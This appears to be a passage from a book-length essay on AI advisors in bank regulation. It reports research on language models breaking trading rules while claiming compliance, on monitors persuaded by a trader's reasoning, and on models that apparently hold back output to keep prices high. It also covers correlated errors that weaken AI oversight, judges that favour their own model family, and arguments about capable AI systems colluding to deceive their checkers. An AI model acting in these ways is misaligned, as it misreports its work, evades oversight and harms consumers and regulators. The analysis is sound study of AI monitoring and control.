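Cheaper inspections reduce violations without leading to more inspections. The inspection rate has to keep the firm indifferent between complying and violating, and the regulator's costs do not affect the firm. But cheaper inspections are worthwhile even when violations are rare, so the firm cannot violate as often before the regulator would want to inspect every time. By the same logic, doubling the penalty would halve the number of inspections and leave the violation rate unchanged. The reply that penalties still influence managers is correct but limited, because a regulator that responds to a higher penalty by inspecting less gives up the extra deterrence.

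The regulator's expected loss in this game is always c/d, so it falls whenever the regulator's AI lowers the cost of inspections by a larger factor than the firm's AI lowers the chance of detection. Here the cost falls to a fifth and the chance of detection only to a half. The regulator still has to inspect twice as often, which could be a problem if firms object or officials have to attend.

Deterrence fails once d falls below g/P, which is 0.2 in this example. At d = 0.15, a firm that is certain of an inspection expects to pay 0.15 × 500 = 75 for a violation that gains it 100, so it always violates. If an inspection costs 4, a fall in d from just above 0.2 to just below it raises the violation rate from 5% to 100% and the expected loss from 20 to 324. Cheaper inspections cannot prevent this, so the regulator has to raise d, raise the penalty or make the violation less profitable. Real firms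 have different gains, so they would not all start violating at the same value of d, but a regulator that watched only its inspection costs could still fail to notice that d was nearing the threshold.

The game makes the regulator's task easier than it is in reality, partly because the regulator can inspect as often as it likes. A regulator with enough staff to inspect only 10 of 200 filings, picked at random, reaches 5% of them. With d = 0.8, the expected penalty for a violation is then 0.05 × 0.8 × 500 = 20, far too little to deter a firm that gains 100. AI matters to such a regulator mainly because it can increase the number of inspections or choose them better.

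The game also models only deliberate violations. If a bank's advisor misclassifies loans because of a flaw the managers have not noticed, the expected penalty does not affect the error rate until somebody discovers the flaw. The principal–agent–AI problem is most serious in such cases, and more inspections help mainly by revealing the flaw to the bank.

The game may be too pessimistic in one respect, though. If the regulator could publicly commit to inspecting slightly more than 25% of firms at random, no firm would expect to gain from a violation, and the expected loss would fall from 25 to about 5, the cost of the inspections. Human officials may be tempted to skip inspections once violations become rare, so the commitment could be more credible if a program drew the names and officials could not overrule it.

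### Eighty firms that learn where the line is

In the inspection game, a firm either violates a rule or doesn't. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (Xufeng He, 2026) simulates firms that can also move close to the legal line without crossing it. The simulation tests whether firms do this more often when rules become "computable", meaning that a program can read them and check conduct against them.

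Each simulated market has 80 firms, a regulator, and consumers who respond to price, quality, reputation and the risk they perceive. In each of 240 periods, every firm picks one of seven strategies, from doing more than the rule requires to openly breaking it. Strategies closer to breaking the rule cost less and generally do more harm. The firms use Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a running estimate of each action's profit in each situation and gradually picks the most profitable one more often. They also copy profitable competitors.

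A firm's conduct has a risk score, which the rule initially limits to 0.58. A firm counts as near the line if its score is at the limit or no more than 0.045 below it. Xufeng He ran five regulatory regimes 30 times each. Two regimes have fixed rules, which are ambiguous in one and computable in the other. In the other three, the rules are computable and the regulator responds to what it observes. In the first of these, it adjusts the limit and the audit rate when harm or clustering rises. In the second, it uses Q-learning to learn when to tighten or relax them. The third is an "anti-gaming" design with partly random audits and a check on outcomes. The table gives averages over the last 30% of each run.

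| Regime | Firms near the line | Firms over the line | Consumer harm | Index of rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, fixed | 36.7% | 22.3% | 0.175 | 0 |
| Computable, fixed | 41.1% | 27.1% | 0.202 | 0 |
| Computable, adjusted | 40.9% | 22.4% | 0.194 | 0.244 |
| Computable, learning regulator | 38.2% | 18.5% | 0.183 | 3.111 |
| Computable, anti-gaming | 38.0% | 21.1% | 0.177 | 0.200 |

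Making the fixed rules computable moved more firms close to the line and more firms over it, and harm rose by about 15%. Adjusting the rules afterwards lowered harm slightly but hardly changed the clustering, because many firms moved to the new line.

The regulator in the simulation sees a noisy signal of each firm's conduct, and computable rules make the signal more precise. The share of firms that appeared to be near the line rose from 28.1% to 40.3%, but the share actually near it rose only about a third as much. A real supervisor that introduced machine-readable reporting and saw a jump in clustering would therefore have to work out how much of the jump was new behaviour and how much was existing behaviour that the reporting had revealed. Comparing a sample of firms' underlying records from before and after the change would help.

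The learning regulator reduced violations more than any other regime, but it changed the rules constantly. Its index of rule changes was about 13 times that of the regulator that made ordinary adjustments. A bank could hardly plan its lending around limits that changed this often, and courts might object. Xufeng He suggests that this regulator may have had too little training and that its objective did not fully reflect the value of stable rules. An authority could make the same mistake with a much better learning system if it left stability out of the objective.

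The anti-gaming design worked better than ordinary adjustment without a larger audit budget. It randomly varied which firms received attention and used a noisy, partly delayed measure of harm to trigger intervention, even against firms that met the formal limit. When Xufeng He removed this outcome check in a smaller set of runs, harm rose from 0.177 to 0.197. Removing the random variation raised harm only to 0.179. Raising the audit rate from 12% to 16% without the anti-gaming features left harm at 0.196. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from checking outcomes.

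The outcome check had drawbacks. Interventions rose from 4.1% to 9.8% of cases, and each one would take up officials' time and give the firm something to contest. The use of loopholes, one of the seven strategies, also rose slightly, from 11.4% to 12.6%. Xufeng He recommends that such a check lead to a review rather than automatic liability, and that firms receive reasons and be able to challenge it. Randomness should affect only the choice of whom to examine, without changing what the law requires.

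With the anti-gaming design, computable rules caused about as much harm as ambiguous rules did with no special design (0.177 against 0.175). In this simulation, the extra checks mostly offset the harm that computability had added. Clear rules can also reduce honest firms' need for legal advice and their accidental violations, but the harm score does not count those benefits.

These results depend on assumptions that nobody has fitted to a real market. In the model, computable rules make the signal more precise, let firms adjust faster, make firms more likely to copy one another and increase the harm from loopholes. With the more precise signal alone, 37.6% of firms were near the line, hardly more than under ambiguous rules. Most of the increase therefore comes from the other assumptions, which are plausible but could be wrong. The size of the effect also depends on what counts as "near".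 When Xufeng He widened the band from 0.045 to 0.080, the difference between computable and ambiguous rules shrank from 4.5 to 1.2 percentage points, and the effect of the anti-gaming design on clustering disappeared.

The simulated firms also chose open noncompliance 48.5% of the time under fixed computable rules, even in a variant with high penalties. This hardly resembles banking, where a supervisor can remove a manager or withdraw a licence. The model also leaves out courts, lobbying and lawyers. The paper's small p-values show only that the results are stable from run to run, not that real firms behave this way. The simulation is best read as a demonstration that clear rules and profit-seeking search can produce clustering near the limit of what the rules allow, and as a source of hypotheses about how to reduce it.

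If a rule is computable, a firm's AI advisor can test thousands of hypothetical arrangements against a copy of the rule before the firm files anything. The firm then doesn't need 240 rounds of feedback from a supervisor, which real firms do not get in any reasonable time.

Regulation is moving towards rules that software can read. The FCA's machine-readable rulebook service lets firms match rules to their products, compare current and future versions of the rules, and supply reliable data to AI tools, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Daily FSR Update* (2026). This is a smaller step than the one in the simulation, because software that can retrieve a rule's text still has to interpret it. The FCA's Consumer Duty also judges firms by their customers' outcomes, as The Paypers notes, so British firms already face something like the outcome check. A researcher could test part of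 the theory by checking whether firms' reported figures have moved closer to numerical limits since the service opened in August 2026.

### Can language models obey financial rules and spot violations?

Both the game and the simulation assume that software does what its owner wants. Laboratory tests can check this assumption for language models, which underlie many new advisors. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested four recent models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) as traders that must follow rules and as monitors that look for violations.

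As a trader, each model started with $100,000 and made three decisions a day for ten days. The rules varied, and some were loosely based on those of the United States, Hong Kong or mainland China. One of these banned trades at a price more than 10% away from the previous day's close. A conventional program checked each order and blocked any that broke a rule or that the account could not cover.

GPT-6 Astra broke a trading rule in 8.0% of its orders, Claude Fable in 11.5% and Kimi K3 in 11.8%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed too few sessions for a comparable figure. GPT-6 Astra's rate is lower partly because it placed no orders in 42.5% of its sessions. A model can also mention a rule and still break it. An older DeepSeek model wrote that the price had risen 15.4%, far beyond the 10% limit, then proposed selling 900 shares at that price and described the order as compliant.

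The rate of rule-breaking varied with the instructions. When told to seek returns within the rules, GPT-6 Astra broke a rule in 6.9% of orders and Claude Fable in 7.2%. When told only to maximize profit and to push every boundary, they did so in 11.7% and 13.6%. Kimi K3's rate fell slightly, from 13.6% to 12.3%. All three models broke rules more often when instructed to be aggressive than when instructed to be conservative. Luo and colleagues call these comparisons descriptive, because the models faced different price movements under different instructions.

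These results partly support both sides of the argument about penalties. A manager who fears a fine can choose more cautious instructions, and these seem to reduce violations. But even with the instruction to stay within the rules, the violation rate was about 7% or more, so a manager can't fully control the advisor through instructions alone. For rules this simple, the remedy is the program that blocked the orders, which a firm could run itself. A firm depends much more on the model's reliability when a rule requires judgement that no simple program can supply.

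As monitors, the models examined 900 marked trading records, half of which belonged to artificial manipulation schemes such as spoofing, in which a trader places large orders and cancels them before anyone can accept them. Luo and colleagues scored the monitors with F1, which is high only if a monitor finds most of the manipulation and most of its alerts are correct.

| Monitor | F1 | Share of manipulation found | Share of alerts that were correct |
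|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.6% | 70.9% | 62.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62.4% | 76.7% | 61.6% |
| Claude Fable | 70.0% | 75.3% | 75.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.9% | 91.7% | 59.5% |
| Hand-written rules | 70.0% | 72.2% | 79.7% |
| Logistic regression | 89.2% | 90.4% | 90.4% |

Logistic regression is an old and cheap statistical method that adds up weighted measurements, in this case 17 of them, such as how often an account switched between buying and selling. It had an advantage over the language models because it was trained on 900 labelled examples of the same kinds of manipulation, while they were given none. It might do much worse on a scheme unlike those examples. Still, a supervisor with good records of past cases should try such a method before paying for a language model, and could use the language model for cases unlike any in the records.

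False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice, because real manipulation is much rarer than in the test. Judging by its figures, Claude Fable flagged roughly a quarter of the innocent records. If 10 in every 1,000 records were manipulative, a monitor with the same error rates would find seven or eight of them and raise about 250 false alarms.

The monitors' judgements also depended on the accounts' names. The scores above come from a version of the test with neutral names. When the names hinted at each account's role in the scheme, the models' F1 scores were 8 to 18 percentage points higher, although the trades were identical. A test with revealing names would therefore overstate how well the models can detect manipulation from the trades. Real manipulators are unlikely to give their accounts revealing names, and they could choose names that suggest innocence.

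The last experiment comes closest to a regulator's advisor reading what a firm's advisor has written. Luo and colleagues took 256 orders from the older DeepSeek model, half of which the program had blocked, and asked each of the four models whether each order should go through. Claude Fable wrongly accepted 8 of the 128 blocked orders when it saw only the rules, the account and the order, and 19 when it also saw the trader's reasoning and claim of compliance. The effect was clear only for Claude Fable, and Kimi K3 accepted slightly fewer blocked orders when it saw the explanation.

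If we put Claude Fable's figures into the inspection game, the explanation lowers d from about 0.94 to 0.85. With the other numbers unchanged, the firm's violation rate rises from 5.3% to 5.9%, much less than when d was halved. However, the DeepSeek model had not written its explanations to persuade a monitor. A firm's advisor that had learned from earlier reviews which explanations succeed might lower d further, but nobody has tested this.

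All the monitors already had an instruction not to treat the trader's explanation as authoritative. Claude Fable did much better when Luo and colleagues also told it to check the order against figures such as the available cash, holdings and price limits, and to compare each factual claim in the explanation with the account. It then wrongly accepted only 2 of the 128 blocked orders, fewer than when it had not seen the explanation, and rejected none of the valid ones. A supervisor may therefore not need to hide a bank's explanations from its own advisor if it can specify which figures the advisor has to check. This is easier for cash and price limits than for judgements about whether a loan is safe.

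## Can advisors serving different institutions stay independent of one another?

A regulator's check is useful mainly for catching faults that the firm's own check missed. If both institutions use AI advisors, the advisors may miss the same faults, or they may gradually start behaving in ways that score well for both of them at the public's expense. Researchers have measured shared mistakes among language models in many laboratory tests since 2025, but not between a real firm's advisor and its regulator's. Evidence on this kind of cooperation is more limited and comes mostly from economic theory, simulated markets and an unresolved argument about systems far more capable than today's.

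### What a second check adds

Suppose the bank's advisor misses 10% of the faults in its loan classifications, and the supervisor's advisor also misses 10%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of faults. Let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both advisors always miss the same faults. For two checks that each miss a share p of faults:

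share missed by both = p² + r × p(1 − p)

With p = 0.1, the probability that both advisors miss a fault is 0.01 + 0.09r, or 6.4% at r = 0.6. Out of 1,000 faults, the bank's advisor alone would miss 100. An independent second advisor would reduce that to 10, but at r = 0.6 both advisors miss 64.

The supervisor could easily overlook the problem. If it tests its advisor on a random sample of faults, the advisor catches 90%. But if the bank corrects whatever its own advisor finds, only the faults that advisor missed reach the supervisor, whose advisor catches just 36% of them. In the inspection game, d (the chance that an inspection finds a fault) would be 0.36 for these honest mistakes. Old filings are also a poor test because they contain the mistakes of the people who prepared them, not those of the bank's current advisor.

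Some correlation is unavoidable, since some faults are hard for anyone to spot. Even two human inspectors who had never met would miss some of the same faults. So the useful comparison is between the r of two AI advisors and the r the supervisor could get from another kind of check.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one public set of results, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong answers. On a larger set with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking. These percentages measure how alike two models' mistakes are, not how often both models are wrong, so they are not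 values of r.

Models from the same company agreed on more of their mistakes, but only by 2.2 percentage points on the first set and 6.6 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related. A bank and its supervisor could buy from different companies and still get almost the same model.

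Two very accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right, so a fair measure of their similarity has to subtract the agreement expected from accuracy alone. If two independent models are each right 90% of the time, both are right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. Two models with the same accuracy that match on 91% have 9 of the 18 possible percentage points of extra agreement, which gives a similarity of 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of the trend.

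More recent models fit this pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models judged which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula above gives a similar figure, 7.4, for two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time. A group of ten judges built on five small models that anyone can download had a lower correlation, 0.21, but these judges were right 63% of the time.

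Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli counted the majority opinion of 100 people as correct, so some of the shared errors on ambiguous sentences may be readings that many people would accept. Capital rules also contain many ambiguous sentences, and a supervisor would want to know when a second reading exists.

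*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports the highest correlation between different companies' models. It found a correlation of 0.77 among the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and contrasts this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The 0.77 should be treated with more caution because Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome. When an event happens, everyone who gave it less than 100% is wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation between any two cautious forecasters. The figure for human forecasters also comes from a different study.

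### Does it help to choose another supplier?

If a bank and its supervisor used the same model, their errors would probably be much more alike than these figures suggest. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated the correlation between the votes of several copies of one model, and *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 image-reading models within and across model families. The table applies the formula to each result, again assuming each advisor misses 10% of faults.

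| Models compared | Source | Correlation of errors | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of Qwen3 | *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* | 0.94–0.97 | 9.5–9.7% |
| Copies of MiniMax | *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* | 0.66–0.71 | 7.0–7.4% |
| Image models, same family | *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 | 7.0% |
| Image models, different families | *Hidden Clones* | 0.53 | 5.8% |
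| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 6.0% |
| Nine models, seven families | Kohli | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| A leading model and a small open one | Hossain and colleagues | 0.07 | 1.6% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the tasks differ, and none of the tasks resembles reviewing a capital filing. Still, a second copy of the same model can be almost useless as a check. Another company's model is better, but it leaves several times as many faults undetected as an independent check would.

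Using models from different companies does not always make advisors more independent. Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. The models' average errors on each question correlated at about 0.65 by the more robust measures, and models from the same family were no more alike than models from different families.

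Pairing a strong model with a weak one, as in the last row of the table, can reduce shared errors but produces many more false objections. Suppose the bank's advisor is wrong in 8% of cases. If the supervisor adds an equally accurate model with r = 0.56, both are wrong in 4.8% of cases. If it adds a model that is wrong in 34% of cases but has r = 0.07, both are wrong in only 3.6%. (With unequal error rates p and q, the formula becomes pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).) But the weak model would also dispute the bank's correct classification in about 30 of every 100 cases, compared with 3 for the strong one. With so many false objections to sort through, officials might stop reading them.

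A supervisor could instead look for a strong model that happens to fail differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose a test that needs only samples of text from each model. A compression program shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns, so if two models write in similar patterns, their texts compress better together than separately. Among 38 models, the pairs that differed most on this measure shared about half as many failures as the most similar pairs, after a correction for chance (0.086 against 0.167). Similarity in the meaning of the models' answers made almost no difference. The relationship is modest, so the test could narrow the candidates but couldn't replace trying them on files with known faults.

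### Leniency towards similar models

An advisor that shares another model's mistakes will tend to accept them, because it would have given the same answer. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for the models' accuracy.

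Measuring favouritism is harder when the better answer is a matter of opinion, because a judge that often prefers its own model family's responses may be right that they are better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, avoided this problem by comparing different judges' verdicts on the same responses. Each of four older model families got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from its own family's judge than from the others. The judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and allowing for this familiarity removed 61% of the statistical effect. A bigger problem was that the judges changed their verdict on 55.4% of the response pairs when the order was reversed.

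Removing the supplier's name from filings would not solve this. In a test on medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were slightly less likely to call a response unacceptable when a model from their own family wrote it. The *CAREBench* result is closest to a supervisor's work because the judges decided whether each response was acceptable rather than which of two was better.

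A bias of a few points would hardly matter for a filing with an obvious error, but it could decide borderline cases. It would also favour banks that use the supervisor's supplier. If banks noticed, they would have a reason to switch to that supplier, and the supervisor's advisor would then miss more of their faults.

### What a common supplier adds

Two advisors from one supplier can also change at the same time. Suppose an update leads their shared foundation model to treat partly secured loans as fully secured. The bank's advisor starts to put these loans in the safer class, and on the same day the supervisor's advisor stops flagging this as an error. Because both changed, the number of disagreements between them stays level or falls. If only one had changed, the number would have jumped and somebody would probably have investigated. The supervisor could keep its old version for a few months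 after banks move to the new one, if the supplier still supports it, but it would then get improvements, including security fixes, later than the banks.

A supervisor responsible for many banks cannot avoid sharing a supplier with some of them. Suppose three suppliers serve 50%, 30% and 20% of 200 banks. The supervisor shares a supplier with 100 banks if it chooses the largest and with 40 if it chooses the smallest. If r is 0.95 for a shared model and 0.56 otherwise, the average share of faults missed by both the bank's advisor and the supervisor's is 7.8% with the largest supplier and 6.7% with the smallest. Choosing the smallest supplier is better, but the gain is limited because even competing models share many errors.

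The supplier also has its own interests, and may earn far more from the 200 banks than from their one supervisor. If the supervisor's advisor exposed a flaw in the banks' advisors, the supplier would be helping one client embarrass the others and revealing a defect in its own product. Even without hiding anything, it could give the supervisor's requests a lower priority or be slow to look for faults that both products share. A contract can require the supplier to tell all its clients about a known defect at the same time, but it cannot require the supplier to find defects that it has little reason to look for.

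A bank and its supervisor also need to keep their data separate. Separate storage helps keep one client's documents out of another's answers, but feedback is harder to contain. If the supervisor's officials mark which of their advisor's warnings were useful, and the supplier uses those marks to improve its general model, the bank's advisor may become better at predicting what the supervisor objects to. The supervisor's criteria would then have leaked even if no confidential filing had. A supervisor would therefore have to keep its corrections out of the supplier's training data as strictly as its case files. This argument is based on how suppliers work, not on documented cases between a bank and its supervisor.

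### What could replace a bribe?

For decades, economists have studied cooperation between inspectors and the people they inspect. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a 1985 working paper published as a journal article in 1986, models an organisation with a principal, a supervisor who gathers information and an agent who does the work. In the banking example, the principal is the public authority, the agent is the bank, and Tirole's "supervisor" is an individual inspector.

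The inspector sometimes finds proof that the bank's loans are riskier than it reported. The inspector can hide the proof but can't invent it. If a report to the authority would cost the bank b, the bank will pay up to b for silence. Secret payments are risky and awkward to spend, so each euro may be worth only a fraction k to the inspector. The authority can prevent the deal by paying a reward w for reporting, as long as:

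w ≥ k × b

In the earlier example, reclassifying 500 million euros of loans saved the bank 20 million euros of capital. If that capital costs the bank 5% a year more than borrowing would, silence is worth a million euros a year to the bank. With k = 0.5, the reward would have to be at least 500,000 euros. An authority that doesn't want to pay such rewards can instead reduce k through criminal penalties, regular rotation of inspectors and limits on taking a job at the bank afterwards.

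A bribe, like a fine, can work only on the people who configure an AI advisor. Bribing them may be worth more than bribing an inspector who can hide evidence about one bank, because an engineer who changes how the advisor applies a rule affects every filing it reviews.

The closest thing to a payment for the advisor itself is whatever raises its score in training. Suppose the supervisor's developers train its advisor on the results of past cases, with +1 for a warning that officials uphold, −3 for one that they overturn after the bank objects, and 0 for silence. A warning raises the advisor's expected score only if officials will uphold it more than 75% of the time. If the bank's advisor makes objections so easy that the bank contests every warning, and officials uphold only 70% of them, the supervisor's advisor will learn to stay silent, even though most of the warnings it no longer gives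 would have been right. The bank gets the silence it would otherwise have had to buy, without anyone offering or accepting a payment. Tirole's condition still applies in a modified form, which requires the score for a correct report to exceed what the advisor gains on average by saying nothing.

Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to a bank that pays the inspector not to look at all, rather than to hide what the inspector has found. They conclude that the principal can ignore deals not to look when supervision is cheap and likely to turn up information. This is encouraging for AI, which makes looking cheap. But an advisor can still learn not to look if its developers score only the warnings it gives. An advisor given 200 filings could get a perfect score by giving ten warnings that were sure to be right, even if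 it missed problems in the other 190.

### Language models that keep prices high

Advisors could also come to cooperate by repeatedly responding to each other. Researchers have mostly studied this among competing sellers, where tacit collusion means keeping prices high without an agreement. Suppose two firms produce at no cost, and the price is 100 minus their total output. In the Nash equilibrium, where neither firm can gain by changing its output alone, each produces 33.3 and earns about 1,111. If both cut output to 25, the price rises from 33.3 to 50 and each earns 1,250. But either firm could then raise its output to 37.5 and earn 1,406, which would reduce the other's profit to 938.

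In a single round, this temptation prevents cooperation. Over many rounds, each firm can threaten to go back to 33.3 permanently if the other cheats. The threat deters cheating if a firm values next round's profit at more than about 53% of this round's.

Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, tested whether language models restrict output without being told to cooperate. Firms in a Cournot market choose how much to produce. In each period, a model chose its firm's output and how much to invest in lowering its costs. It saw its own past decisions, costs and profits, the market price and the total output, but not the market's equations or its competitor's identity. Most runs lasted 300 periods.

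GPT-4 found the best response in all three runs against a program that always played the equilibrium strategy. It settled at the equilibrium in all three runs against a program that chose the most profitable response to the previous period. But in nine runs between two copies of GPT-4, the firms sometimes produced only half of the equilibrium output. Average prices over the last 50 periods ranged from about 1.1 to over 1.8 times the equilibrium price, and prices occasionally exceeded twice the equilibrium price.

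In a market of five unequal firms, prices averaged 12 to 32% above the equilibrium. The four larger firms produced less than their equilibrium amounts, while the smallest, with 5% of the market, produced more and earned over twice its equilibrium profit. When Deshpande and Jacobson replaced GPT-4 at the two largest firms with the best-response program, prices fell almost to the equilibrium. Using this remedy in a real market would require knowing each firm's profit function well enough to calculate the best response.

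Deshpande and Jacobson conclude that the models held back deliberately. They note that the models invested close to the optimal amount, and that from any point in the two-firm runs, best responses would have led back to the equilibrium within about three rounds on average. This makes incompetence less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a model could be good at choosing investment and poor at choosing output. Economists usually look for punishment as evidence of collusion, so a direct test would be to force one firm to raise its output for a few rounds and see whether the other retaliated. Consumers pay the higher price either way, but the remedy may differ, because better feedback could correct a failure to optimise but might make real collusion more stable.

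The two-firm result comes from copies of one old model. GPT-4 was better at finding the equilibrium than the later GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, so it is hard to predict how current models would behave.

A bank and its supervisor could gain different things from cooperating than two sellers could. They disagree about how much capital the bank should hold, but both save effort when the filing is tidy, the supervisor asks no questions and the bank contests nothing. If the developers of both advisors reward low workloads, the advisors could settle into a routine that leaves bad loans unexamined. Completing 300 rounds would take 75 years with quarterly filings, but little more than a year of working days with daily monitoring. The continuous data links that help a supervisor catch problems early could therefore also give the advisors many more chances to adapt to each other.

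### Programs that can read each other

Repetition is unnecessary if programs can read each other's code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described this possibility in 2004 and called it program equilibrium. Suppose the two firms above play only one round, and each must hand its decision to a program that can read the other firm's program. Each firm submits this program: "If the other program's text is identical to this one, produce 25. Otherwise, produce 33.3." Both produce 25 and earn 1,250. A firm that submits anything else faces an output of 33.3 and can earn at most 1,111, so neither has a reason to change its program.

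Two firms that could not read each other's programs could not sustain this in a single round. But the arrangement fails if the texts differ by even one comma. Caspar Oesterheld later proposed a more robust program, which usually runs a copy of the other program and imitates its choice. If both programs did only this, each would simulate the other simulating it, and they would never finish. So with a small probability, say 5%, the program cooperates without running anything. When both firms use such a program, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average, and both cooperate. If a rival always produced 37.5, the program would nearly always produce 37.5 too, and the rival would earn less than by cooperating.

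Language models don't fit the theory neatly, because another program can roughly predict what a model will do by running it, but not by reading its billions of numerical parameters. If a bank and its supervisor use the same foundation model, the bank can run its own copy with a guess at the supervisor's instructions and see how it responds to a draft filing, without either institution revealing any code. This is another reason for a supervisor to keep its instructions confidential and to avoid using the same model as the banks.

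A program equilibrium requires each program to respond to the other's code, so a supervisor does not create one just by demanding access to the bank's advisor. One-way access can also make the bank's threats more credible. If the supervisor can see that the bank's advisor will contest every warning regardless of the cost, it may issue fewer warnings. To counter this, the supervisor's officials would have to commit to pursuing serious faults however much the bank objects.

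### How fragile is collusion?

Drexler discussed collusion among AI systems in the 2019 report on services and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. The argument is about systems far more capable than people, which might give deceptive answers in pursuit of their own goals. Drexler argued that collusion depends on conditions that designers control, in reply to the many researchers who assumed that such systems would all collude and so would be useless as checks on one another. The table lists those conditions and applies them to two advisors, one serving a bank and the other serving the bank's supervisor.

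| Condition | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | Bank's and supervisor's advisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Two |
| Effect of one refusal | Collusion continues | Collusion fails | Collusion fails |
| Histories and objectives | Similar | Different or opposed | Mostly opposed objectives, perhaps the same model |
| Communication | Free | A few narrow channels | Filings, questions and inspections |
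| Rounds | Many, with visible actions | One, with little visible | Many, but slow so far |
| Knowledge of these conditions | Shared | Not shared | Partly shared |

Drexler points out that good engineering already favours most of the conditions that make collusion harder. If several different services propose and criticise plans, any one critic can expose a deception. If each service is a fixed version that treats every problem separately, it has no past favours to return.

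Critics answer that if 20 systems much more capable than people would all do better by cooperating, they will probably find a way to do so that their designers did not foresee. Each system could predict how the others would reason, and cooperate only if they would too, much like programs that read each other's code. Giving the systems different goals may not prevent this, because both sides can still do better by making a deal than by fighting. Some critics add that systems built to catch each other's deceptions would get a lot of practice at reasoning about deception.

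Neither side has proved its case. The critics' argument is strongest if the systems have lasting goals and can predict one another accurately, while Drexler's is strongest for systems that answer one question at a time and keep nothing afterwards. Today's institutional advisors are in between, since many keep records and some plan over long tasks, but they are far from the systems the critics have in mind.

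Drexler's argument is weaker in the banking case for two reasons. First, it is most convincing for large groups of systems, and this case has only two advisors. Some people who accept the argument for large groups still expect two very capable, unrestricted systems to collude. Second, the argument assumes a designer who can choose all the systems and the connections between them, but nobody designs the bank's advisor and the supervisor's advisor as a pair.

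Measurements of shared error matter here too, because Drexler relies on the critics differing from each other. Suppose each critic has a 30% chance of exposing a deceptive answer. Ten independent critics would all miss it only 2.8% of the time (0.7 to the power of ten). Ten copies that always reacted alike would miss it 70% of the time, even without colluding. Adding an outside auditor's advisor to the bank's and the supervisor's would provide another system that could expose a fault, but it would help little if all three ran on the same model.

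A supervisor can act alone on one of Drexler's suggestions by having its advisor review each filing with no memory of earlier dealings with that bank. The advisor could not return a favour or avoid a bank that had contested its warnings, unless its developers retrained it on those disputes. It also could not detect that the bank had moved a few more loans into the safer class every quarter for five years, so a separate program would have to look for such trends.

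## How can advisors that each do their job produce a bad joint result?

Advisors can do harm together without making mistakes or colluding. Suppose 20 banks each file a plan for raising cash in an emergency. Each bank's advisor proposes selling up to 250 million euros of government bonds a day. The supervisor's advisor checks that figure against a limit of 300 million, and every plan passes. But if all 20 banks carry out their plans on the same day, they will try to sell up to 5 billion euros of bonds, and buyers can absorb only 2 billion a day without a sharp fall in price.

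A lower limit of 100 million euros per bank would keep total sales from exceeding 2 billion, but it would also prevent a single bank in trouble from raising cash that the market would easily supply. The right limit for one bank depends on what the other 19 are doing. No bank can work out its own limit, because it doesn't see the other banks' plans. The supervisor does see them, but its advisor has to add them up as well as check each one.

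The evidence that AI advisors could cause this kind of harm comes from theory, simulations and laboratory experiments. The best-documented real case of automated systems doing something similar is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, which happened long before today's advisors existed.

### Consistent decisions, unequal approvals

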